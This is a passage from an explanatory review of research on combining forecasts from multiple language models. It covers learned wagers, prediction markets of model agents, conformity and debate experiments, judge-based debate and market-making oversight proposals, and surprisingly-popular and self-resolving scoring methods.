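| Each knows its true average advantage | 0.09 | almost 0 | 0.50 |
| Each learns the average of the best wagers in hindsight | 0.195 | 0.105 | 0.605 |

Luo and colleagues point out that their method pushes wagers towards zero less strongly and so keeps models taking part. But the payouts suggest that some models wagered too much. A model that set its wagers perfectly would expect at least to break even, whereas all four models lost money on average on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Only two of the losses were clearly more than chance.

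### How well did the learned wagers work?

The experiments used small open models from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical models Aloe 8B and BioMistral 7B. Luo and colleagues compared WALLA with methods that set the weights centrally. StackedGen reads the hidden states of all the models at once, while RouteLLM sets weights from the question and, in the PubMedQA tests, any extra text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the last two rows, one randomly chosen model received an abstract relevant to the question.

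| Test | Best single model | Simple average | WALLA | RouteLLM | StackedGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 79.8 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.8 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.4 | 87.4 | 89.9 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
| PubMedQA, one relevant abstract | – | 76.5 | 82.1 | 79.1 | 84.8 |
| PubMedQA, plus an irrelevant abstract for another model | – | 74.6 | 81.2 | 77.9 | 84.4 |

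WALLA beat the simple average on every test and came within about three points of StackedGen, although each network had access only to its own model's hidden state and payouts. But on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, anyone who knew that Gemma 2 was the best model could have done as well by using it alone.

The experiment that came closest to testing a good minority used BayesX, a set of artificial forecasting questions with known probabilities. Each group had 4, 8 or 12 copies of Gemma 2, and only one copy received evidence about each question. The evidence often moved the correct forecast closer to even odds, so the copy that received it could be less confident than the others. The table shows each pool's distance from the true probabilities, measured by relative entropy in nats (lower is better).

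| Copies | Simple average | Weighted by confidence | WALLA | StackedGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.256 | 0.614 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0.411 | 0.685 | 0.059 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.487 | 0.708 | 0.126 | 0.018 |

Weighting by confidence was worse than simple averaging because it gave more weight to the uninformed copies. With WALLA, the informed copy placed the largest wager on every question, even when it was one of 12. WALLA's error still grew almost sixfold as the number of copies rose from 4 to 12, probably because the uninformed copies' small wagers added up.

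This is good evidence that a single informed member can prevail over a confident majority. But the informed copy was easy to recognise, since only its prompt contained evidence. Nothing in its prompt would set a calibrated model apart from biased ones, so its network would have to learn from payouts alone that the model has an advantage.

Calibrating the members also helped. When Luo and colleagues calibrated only Gemma 2, its average loss on MedMCQA fell by half, so a model has an incentive to correct its own probabilities. Calibrating all four models raised WALLA's accuracy in the last PubMedQA test from 81.2% to 87.2%. This 6-point gain was nearly as large as WALLA's earlier gain over the simple average.

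The method needs many questions with known answers and access to the models' hidden states, which companies usually don't provide for closed models. For closed models, Luo and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can learn to wager from examples in its prompt.

### Asking a model to bet

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether models can choose informative stakes without extra training. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether six other models would answer 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In half the runs, the three predictors also started with a million fictional coins and bet between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds.

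| Coins bet | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger bets were much more likely to be correct, and the largest were correct 99% of the time. Timing may explain part of this. Todasco told the models their results after each of four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, while their winnings let them place larger bets. But 87% is still well below 99%, so the stakes probably also contained information about individual predictions.

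Betting did not clearly improve the predictions, which were correct 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. The difference could be due to chance. The task was easier than forecasting world events, since some of the six models were nearly always right and two were usually wrong.

### A market of identical agents

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) let language models trade with each other. In their main market, which they described in June, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

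A formula set the price and raised it whenever an agent bought. Each agent started with $100, stated its confidence in an answer, and bought if its confidence was higher than the price. It spent a share of its money equal to the difference. At a price of 50 cents, an agent with 95% confidence would spend $45 of its $100, which would move the price to about 68 cents.

The market favoured the right answer on 67.6% of questions, while a single agent was right on 70.2%. The gap is smaller than the 5.2-point margin of error on the market's figure, so it doesn't show that trading made the agents worse. But trading had no visible benefit, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents. The correlation between agents' errors was 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters by the formula for the effective number.

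The agents carried their money from one question to the next over the 50 questions in each run. But all ten were copies of the same model, so none was a better forecaster than the rest, and any agent that became richer was lucky. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a calibrated minority would accumulate wealth.

The stakes also contained little information about which answers to trust. The agents nearly always stated a confidence between 90% and 100%, regardless of how often they were right. They would buy an answer at 85 cents even though they were right only about 70% of the time.

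Begin and colleagues attribute the similar errors to preference tuning, a stage of training in which developers show a model pairs of answers and teach it to favour the one marked as better. In the Tülu 3 family, this stage raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter one. In a third model, from researchers at Princeton, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64.

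These comparisons are good evidence that preference tuning raises the correlation, but a higher correlation isn't necessarily bad for a group. Copies of one model make uncorrelated errors if they guess at random and perfectly correlated errors if they always give the same answer. The Princeton model was right only 54% of the time before tuning, so its low correlation may have come largely from guessing. The large Tülu model's accuracy rose from 68% to 78% as its errors became more alike.

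Mixing model families was a more useful way to reduce the correlation. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for pairs from different families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM). At a correlation of 0.40, ten models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. These figures come from models answering alone, so they don't show that a mixed market would be more accurate. Giving the ten Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, but the gain in accuracy was within the margin of error.

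Begin and colleagues also ran markets in which one or two honest agents faced a majority told to bet against the truth. The price still favoured the right answer somewhat more often than not. This may be because money moved to the honest agents, but the majority also seems to have followed its instructions unreliably. The majority's errors had a correlation of −0.33 with the honest agents' errors, whereas always reversing the model's usual answer would have produced a correlation of about −0.70.

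### Can agents learn from each other's trades?

A well-informed trader has more influence if others can work out what its trades mean. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Spyros Galanis tested this by giving three agents separate clues about whether a company would reach a profit target. In the easiest version, each agent knew whether sales in one country were high, and the company would reach the target if sales were high in at least two of the three countries. An agent with good news should move the price to 75 cents. A second agent with good news can then infer the first clue and move the price to a dollar.

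Galanis ran 3,500 markets in January 2026 with eight models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 3 Flash. Another 576 followed in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the easiest version, 81% of the April markets finished within 10 cents of the correct value. In the hardest version, where agents also had to draw conclusions from trades that did not move the price, 17% did. This was no better than in January, but the newer models were confidently wrong less often. Two thirds of their markets ended near 50 cents.

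More capable models earned more. Galanis's estimates for the first 1,772 markets imply that if two agents each started a market with £1,000, one scoring ten points higher on a general capability index would make about £140 more. Over many markets, this could shift a lot of money to the better models. But every market started with equal budgets, so profits from one market never gave an agent more influence in the next. Telling agents what had worked in earlier markets didn't improve accuracy.

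### Do past profits identify better traders?

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31%. They also traded on Polymarket for the last month and lost an average of 1.1% there. Other people mostly set the prices, so the results don't show whether the models could correct each other, but they are evidence of how unreliable a short record of profits can be. The table splits the Kalshi results into two periods, with the second calculated from the account values.

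| Model | 12 January to 14 February | 15 February to 9 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.4% |

The two models that did worst in the first period lost the least in the second, while two of the three that did best lost the most. Six models over eight weeks is too small a sample to establish a pattern, but a pool that weighted them by their remaining money in mid-February would have favoured the wrong ones over the next three weeks. Heavy trading doesn't indicate knowledge either. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays past markets, an agent using the small model GPT-4.1 nano traded heavily and lost more than an agent that traded at random, mainly because the random agent traded less.

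### Shared errors in simulated asset markets

Agreement among AI traders can make market prices more accurate when the traders have good information. In a simulation from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The models had access to the gap between the price and the true value, and they traded to close it.

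*Machine Spirits* (2026) splits the errors in AI agents' price predictions in markets into a part common to all agents and a part that differed between them. In four of the five models that produced price bubbles, the common part tended to be larger. Gemini models had almost no common error, so adding them to a group of bubble-prone models might provide the unbiased minority that the hypothesis requires. But these results come from markets where every agent used the same model. In mixed markets, more advanced models learned to exploit weaker ones, but this might not correct the price, because a trader can profit from a bubble by buying early and selling before it bursts.

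None of these experiments placed a few calibrated models among others with a shared bias and let all of them keep their winnings. Such a test would need a long series of questions. If the majority's forecasts were only 0.1 too high, calibrated Kelly traders who started with a fifth of the money would typically still have less money than the majority after 50 questions, the number in each of Begin and colleagues' runs.

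## Does a correct minority win a debate between models?

In a debate, members with good reasons can correct a group without staking money. Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In the more common one, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own answers and then vote. In the other, two models argue for different answers in front of a separate judge, who decides.

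Models that revise their answers and vote don't lose a stake when they are confidently wrong, whereas bettors do, so a view's influence depends on how many models hold it and how persuasive they are. To correct the group, persuasion has to move its mean. In the one-sided group, sixteen forecasters answer 0.8 and four correctly answer 0.5, for a mean of 0.74. If everyone moves halfway towards that mean, the sixteen drop to 0.77 and the four rise to 0.62, but the mean stays at 0.74, so the group agrees more without becoming more accurate.

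If only the sixteen mistaken members change their forecasts, the mean falls to 0.72, and each further round removes another tenth of the remaining bias. If only the four correct members change theirs, the mean rises to 0.76. Debate therefore corrects the mean only if the mistaken members give way more than the correct ones do.

### How often is the minority right?

In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models debated 1,754 questions from six tests of science, maths, factual knowledge and common sense. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model first answered alone, then they debated for two rounds and voted. They still split two against one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of these, or 25.5%. Voting gave the right answer on 74.3% of all the questions. Using the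 lone model's answer on only those 175 questions would have raised this to 84.3%.

So the minority was usually wrong. By He and colleagues' count, always siding with it would have lowered accuracy by 19.2 points. This is probably too high, because it assumes that the majority was right in all the other 511 splits, and both sides were probably wrong in some of them. If the majority had been right in all of them, the models would have been right only 74% of the time when all three agreed, no more often than the majority was when they split, which is implausible. But even if the models were never wrong when they all agreed, always siding with the minority would have lowered accuracy by at least 3 points.

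He et al. then trained a small classifier to decide when to overturn the vote. It used 22 features of the debate record, such as who changed position, who introduced new arguments and how often the models endorsed each other's reasoning. It overturned 48 votes, 39 correctly (81.2%), which raised accuracy by 1.7 points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it overturned 164 votes, only 70 correctly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

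He and colleagues blame the judge's failure on blind spots it shared with the debaters. But GPT-4o could partly recognise a correct minority, since 43% of the minorities it sided with were right, compared with 25.5% of all minorities. Its main problem was overturning too many votes. The classifier had an advantage here because He and colleagues chose how confident it had to be before overturning a vote. They set this threshold separately for each of the six tests, using the same questions on which they reported its results. With the best single threshold for all six, the classifier's gain fell to 1.1 points.

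The classifier did best on maths problems, where all 11 of its reversals were correct, compared with three of five on common-sense questions. He and colleagues suggest that a minority that points out an arithmetic mistake leaves clear evidence in the debate, whereas several answers to a common-sense question can seem reasonable.

### Do models give way to better arguments?

Wu, Li and Li's *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used logic puzzles, in which a correct argument can be checked step by step. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Three or four models worked out who was who, discussed one character at a time and then voted on each. Debate raised the share of fully solved puzzles from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

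Even so, majorities were hard to sway. Models that started in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Among those that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. A correct minority therefore depends on the other models being able to follow its argument. Teams that mixed strong models did modestly better than three copies of one strong model, but changing the order or length of the debate hardly helped a weak team.

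The discussion also made each model think through the puzzle again, so the large gains from debate don't show that the models learned from each other. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. When they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: without seeing the others' answers, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and reasons.

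The copies changed 37% of their answers when the researchers simply asked them to reconsider. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after reconsidering alone and to 45.9% after reading the others' reasons. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions scored 77.35% in both cases, because reading the reasons corrected 107 group answers that were wrong after reconsidering alone and reversed 107 that were right.

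Hao and colleagues found that correct answers had some advantage, which a group needs in order to correct itself. They showed copies the others' answers without reasons, and compared copies whose first answers had equal support from the others. Wrong copies with at least one correct peer switched to the correct answer 33% of the time, while correct copies switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time. However, about half of the wrong copies that kept their answers when reconsidering alone had no correct peer to learn from.

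In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a copy's four peers were right. The copy's accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

### How many allies does a model need?

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. People went along with a unanimous group about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time if one other person gave the right answer. In September 2026, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download (*LLMs Trust Their Own*). Each model saw seven scripted answers to questions it had already answered correctly alone. The table shows how often models of different sizes adopted the wrong answer. Size is given in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers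 inside a model.

| Correct answers among the seven | Small models (3–4 billion) | Medium models (7–14 billion) | Large models (27–72 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

One ally helped the large models slightly and did not help the others. Soffer and colleagues conclude that small and medium models give up a wrong answer only once it is outnumbered. This slightly overstates the result, because the error rates of these models had already fallen by more than 40% with three allies, when the wrong answer still led four to three, or was tied if a model counted its own judgement as a vote.

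Asking the models to reason before answering cut the average rate at which they followed a unanimous wrong group from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also made the small models respond more gradually to extra allies.

Labels could give a majority more influence without any evidence that it was right. When the prompt described both a model and the wrong majority as safety-audited or safety-aligned, the model adopted the wrong answer 23.5% of the time. This rose to 35.8% when one peer without the credential gave the correct answer. The credentials were only text in the prompt, so unlike a wager, they carried no penalty for being wrong.

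Telling models to stand firm isn't a solution either, because it would make the mistaken majority as stubborn as the correct minority. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models. When their peers all agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned a correct one on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of factual recall questions without answer options. Instructions that helped models resist wrong peers also made them reject correct ones. Reasoning can help more because it gives a model something to check the others' answers against.

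### What remains after a model gives in

A model that joins the majority may still hold some of the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, October 2026) tested this with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer "Madrid", a model first has to work out that the country is Spain, which nobody mentions in the conversation. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.

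Ni and Zou used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is inclined to produce. They checked whether the unspoken step, "Spain" in this example, was among the top 100 words or word fragments just as the model began its new answer. In models that had given in, the step appeared in the top 100 more often than an unrelated place or institution did. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma 4 E4B, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's difference rose to 25 points when the researchers hid the model's own first answer from it.

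Ni and Zou caution that this doesn't show what the models believe. A model could work out "Spain" from the question and still accept the group's answer. When they strengthened the internal signal for the missing step, the original answer returned in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated signal. It had no effect in the other two models.

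In free debates among copies of the same model, Ni and Zou inferred the group's votes from the models' internal activity, but these votes were no more accurate than the answers the models stated after the first round. Recording every answer before the discussion starts is a simpler way to keep a minority's information.

How often a model gives in to the group also depends on whether it can see its earlier answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when its first answer was visible and 89% when it was hidden. Llama showed the opposite pattern, giving in on 90% with its answer visible and 71% with it hidden, so showing models their earlier answers won't always protect a minority.

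### Deliberation about real events

A good argument can sometimes establish the answer to a logic or general-knowledge question, but questions about world events may have only incomplete or ambiguous evidence. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions. The models read up to ten articles, published as late as the day after a market was resolved, and decided whether the event had happened, which is closer to fact-checking than to forecasting.

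Two of the models were DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The third was GPT-5 nano according to the text, but GPT-4o according to the results tables. When the models answered independently and Kota weighted their votes by confidence, the group was right 83.43% of the time, compared with 82.42% for the best single model. When the models read each other's reasoning and could revise their answers, the group was right 76.11% of the time. Kota attributes the drop to models changing correct answers after reading the reasoning of confident models.

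Kota's own counts contradict this explanation. The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The gap between the two methods is about 87 questions. Even if every harmful change had made the group get a question wrong, and none of the good changes had helped it, persuasion would explain only about half of that gap.

Most of the difference must therefore have existed before the models saw each other's answers. When all three models agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time in the deliberation test and 88% of the time in the independent test. The two tests used different prompts for the first answer, which may explain the gap. The deliberation prompt also told models to change their answers only if they found a specific mistake, so there was little persuasion to measure.

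The independent votes are more informative about minorities. The models split two against one on 211 questions, with the majority right on only 57.8% of them and the lone model right on the other 42.2%. The lone model's rate is much higher than the 25.5% in *Minority Sentinel*, partly because one side must be right on a yes/no question. Picking the correct side every time would have raised accuracy by about 7 points. The models' average confidence did not help predict which splits the majority would get right.

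In other cases there was no correct minority. One question asked whether a US budget law would cut Medicaid by at least $800 billion, and the correct answer was "yes". All three models found figures that pointed to cuts of about $825 billion, but they answered "no" because none of the articles confirmed that the bill had become law. Discussion was unlikely to correct this mistake because all three models had reasoned in the same way, an example of the correlated errors that also limit averaging.

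Some evidence suggests that deliberation helps mixed groups with actual forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. When the three models had the same information and could revise after reading each other's forecasts, their log loss fell by 0.020, or about 4%. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. The evidence is modest because the researchers tested four kinds of group and only one improved significantly. If deliberation had no effect, there would still be about a 7% chance of at least one result that strong in four independent tests.

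They also gave members of some groups different background information, but the extra information did not make the forecasts more accurate, so we can't learn much about pooling evidence from this part of the experiment. Galanis's markets and *AIA Forecaster* are more informative. In the markets, agents with separate clues usually found the right price on easy problems. In *AIA Forecaster*, the supervisor beat a simple average only when it searched for new evidence. In both cases at least one participant gained new facts, whereas a debate among models that have read the same articles can only change how they interpret them.

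### Debate before a judge

In a debate before a judge, each answer has one advocate, however many models support it, so the four calibrated forecasters would get the same hearing as the sixteen biased ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this form of debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth when an opponent could point out its flaws.

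Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

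These experiments gave the correct side help that a minority of forecasters might not have. The researchers made sure somebody argued for the correct answer, and the debaters could quote passages from the story as proof. No passage can prove that an event next year has a 50% chance of happening rather than 80%. A judge of forecasts would have to settle on a probability, which is harder than choosing between two answers. A judge can also make the group less accurate, as GPT-4o did in *Minority Sentinel* when it judged debates in which no side had a private source to quote.

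### Treating a judge's belief as a price

Evan Hubinger's *AI Safety via Market Making* (2020) uses two models and a human judge. One model, called the market, predicts what the judge will believe after hearing all the arguments. The other, called the adversary, presents arguments one at a time and earns a reward based on how far each one moves the market's prediction. This continues until the adversary can't move the prediction further. The judge then states a belief, and the market learns from the difference between that belief and its own predictions.

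Suppose the market starts at 0.8, but a judge who heard every relevant argument would settle on 0.5. The adversary can earn a reward by presenting the argument that lowers the prediction. Repeating an argument already reflected in the 0.8 would earn nothing. A misleading argument might raise the prediction to 0.9, but the adversary could then earn another reward by refuting it. With enough training, the market should learn to ignore arguments that the adversary is likely to refute later.

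In this scheme, a single well-informed model could correct the price with an argument that the judge could follow and would accept. It wouldn't need enough allies to win a vote, or a third of the money, which the calibrated traders needed even in their best case.

The weakness is that the price depends on what the judge believes rather than on what happens. If the judge shares the majority's bias and no argument can change that, then 0.8 is the correct prediction of what the judge will say. An adversary that knew the true probability was 0.5 would gain nothing by arguing for it. On Kalshi, a trader with the same knowledge could expect to profit by selling the contract at 80 cents. Settling on the outcome is therefore safer for questions that resolve soon, and a judge is more useful for questions that will take decades to resolve or never will.

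## Can the better forecasters be found before outcomes are known?

Traders' wealth, learned weights and trained wagers all depend on past outcomes, and the classifier that overturned majority votes in debates learned from questions with known answers. These methods are little help with questions that take decades to resolve or never do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes threats to humanity's survival as a subject where feedback is slow and there are few good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome.

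One alternative is to ask each member for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. An informed minority may then stand out because its members expect most of the others to get the question wrong.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than the group predicted. Its main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because the city is large and famous. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but can guess that most others will say yes.

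Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, illustrate this with numbers that fit a group of twenty. Sixteen people answer yes and predict that 95% of the group will do the same. The other four answer no and predict that 80% will answer yes. The average prediction is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

Sixteen of the 20 people (80%) answered "yes" and four (20%) answered "no". The method chooses "no", the minority answer, because it got more votes than the predicted 8%.

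This depends on both groups' predictions. If the four assumed that most people agreed with them and predicted that less than 20% would vote "yes", the average prediction would fall below 80% and the method would choose "yes". It would also choose "yes" if the sixteen thought the question was difficult and predicted only 70% "yes" votes, even if the four predicted the vote perfectly.

Asking people how confident they are is not enough. Prelec and colleagues show this by comparing the Philadelphia question with one on whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The table gives the answers of ideal respondents in their model.

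| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those answering no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those answering yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those answering no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, and the mean probability of "yes" is 50% for each, so no method of pooling these forecasts could distinguish the questions. Comparing the votes with the predicted votes does distinguish them, because "yes" is less popular than predicted for Philadelphia and more popular than predicted for Columbia.

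### When does the method work?

Prelec and colleagues prove that if a question has two possible answers and some people get it wrong, the group will on average underestimate the correct answer's share of the vote. People vote for the answer their evidence supports, so an answer gets a larger share if it is true than if it is false. Someone who isn't sure which answer is true predicts a share between those two, which is too low for the true answer.

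The proof assumes a very large group whose members reason perfectly from the same background knowledge. They know how the vote would split under each possible answer, and each has a separate piece of evidence. The method still works when some of these assumptions are relaxed, such as when people predict the vote only for the answer they think more likely.

Even under ideal conditions, the method finds the answer that best fits the group's evidence, which may be misleading. It also chooses an answer rather than a probability. In the one-sided example, where the majority forecasts 0.8 and the true probability is 0.5, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, adapted the idea to probabilities by asking people to predict each other's forecasts. A version that also moved the pooled forecast closer to 0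 or 1 beat the other methods they tested on 500 yes/no problems.

Prelec and colleagues tested the original method on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The questions about capitals suited the method because each one named the state's largest city, which is a tempting wrong answer when it isn't the capital.

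The art questions come closer to showing a shared bias. Professionals knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular method corrected this by accepting the higher price even when only about a quarter of the group voted for it. But all these questions already had answers when people responded, so the results don't show how well the method predicts future events.

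### Paying traders before the outcome is known

A market can also do without outcomes if it pays traders according to a later forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market in which traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else's pay depends on how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. A trader who changes it from q₀ to q earns

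r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where r is the final forecast.

Suppose the forecast is 0.8 and a calibrated trader changes it to 0.5, the true probability. If the final forecast is also 0.5, the trader earns 0.22, the same as the expected profit in a market that settles on the outcome. But if later traders share the majority's bias and return the forecast to 0.8, the trader loses 0.19. A calibrated trader who expects this does better by leaving the forecast at 0.8.

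Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a trader's best strategy when everyone else is honest, but only under strict conditions. Traders must be rational, care only about expected profit and start from the same beliefs. Their evidence must be independent given the outcome, and no piece of it can be almost uninformative or almost conclusive. The final trader must also have enough information beyond what the earlier trader had.

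Without that last condition, a trader can earn more by lying. In one of the paper's examples, the forecast starts at 50%, and the first trader's evidence will either lower it to 49% or raise it to 99%. The evidence lowers it, but the trader reports 99%. The next trader, who has hardly any evidence, believes the report and gives a final forecast of about 99%. The first trader earns about 0.64 and would have earned almost nothing by reporting honestly.

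More independent traders make such a lie less effective. If each trader's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, then by the formula in the proof, 45 later pieces of evidence are enough to guarantee that a liar expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of the liar's true belief. This is a worst-case limit, so fewer may be enough. But a group of AI models, however large, may not contain that much independent evidence, because the models' errors are correlated.

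*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* includes no experiment and describes the results for related methods as mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that an ordinary market settled at its own closing price would be a bubble, because nothing ties the price to a fundamental value. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well self-resolving markets work.

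Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) report more encouraging results from a simpler scheme in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They randomly assigned some people to predict other forecasters' forecasts and others to predict outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But if the other forecasters share a bias, the best prediction of their forecasts includes that bias.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses a simple model in which a group rewards all its members according to its shared conclusion. The reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as the members' information becomes more redundant. Judging each member against a conclusion reached without that member's report keeps the reward from vanishing.

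### Do language models know when the others are wrong?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on five open-weight models, from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3 235B, all weaker than the best models of late 2026. Each model answered every yes/no question 25 times and, in separate prompts, predicted what percentage of language models would answer yes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged across models, with each model's 25 answers treated as a group.

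| Test | Questions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ (facts) | 100 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Com2Sense (common sense, four models) | 100 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 35 | 18.9 | 19.3 |
| Events after the models' training | 100 | 50.1 | 50.5 |

The method made almost no difference, and there were too few questions to distinguish gains this small from chance. A group of copies is also a poor test of the method. A copy that disagrees with the rest may do so by chance, and because the prompts for voting and predicting were separate, a copy predicting the vote didn't know how it had voted.

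Pooling the five models is a better test, since one model may have information the others lack. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that no method, including the surprisingly popular method, consistently helped in this test either. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time, which they take as a sign that the method can favor wrong answers. But the models' majority answers were wrong about four times in five on these questions, so always choosing the opposite of the majority would probably have done about as well.

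The models were better at predicting how other models would vote than at knowing which answers were correct. But the method picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted, so perfect predictions would make it useless. If everyone predicts that 80% will say yes and 80% do, neither answer is surprisingly popular. The method works only if some people are unsure which answer is true and therefore underestimate the votes for the true one.

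Models may also predict each other's answers by treating their own as typical. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs agreed well above chance, although there was no right answer. A model that relies on this similarity will usually predict the majority well. When it is in a correct minority, though, it may wrongly predict that the others agree with it, which can stop the method from finding the right answer.

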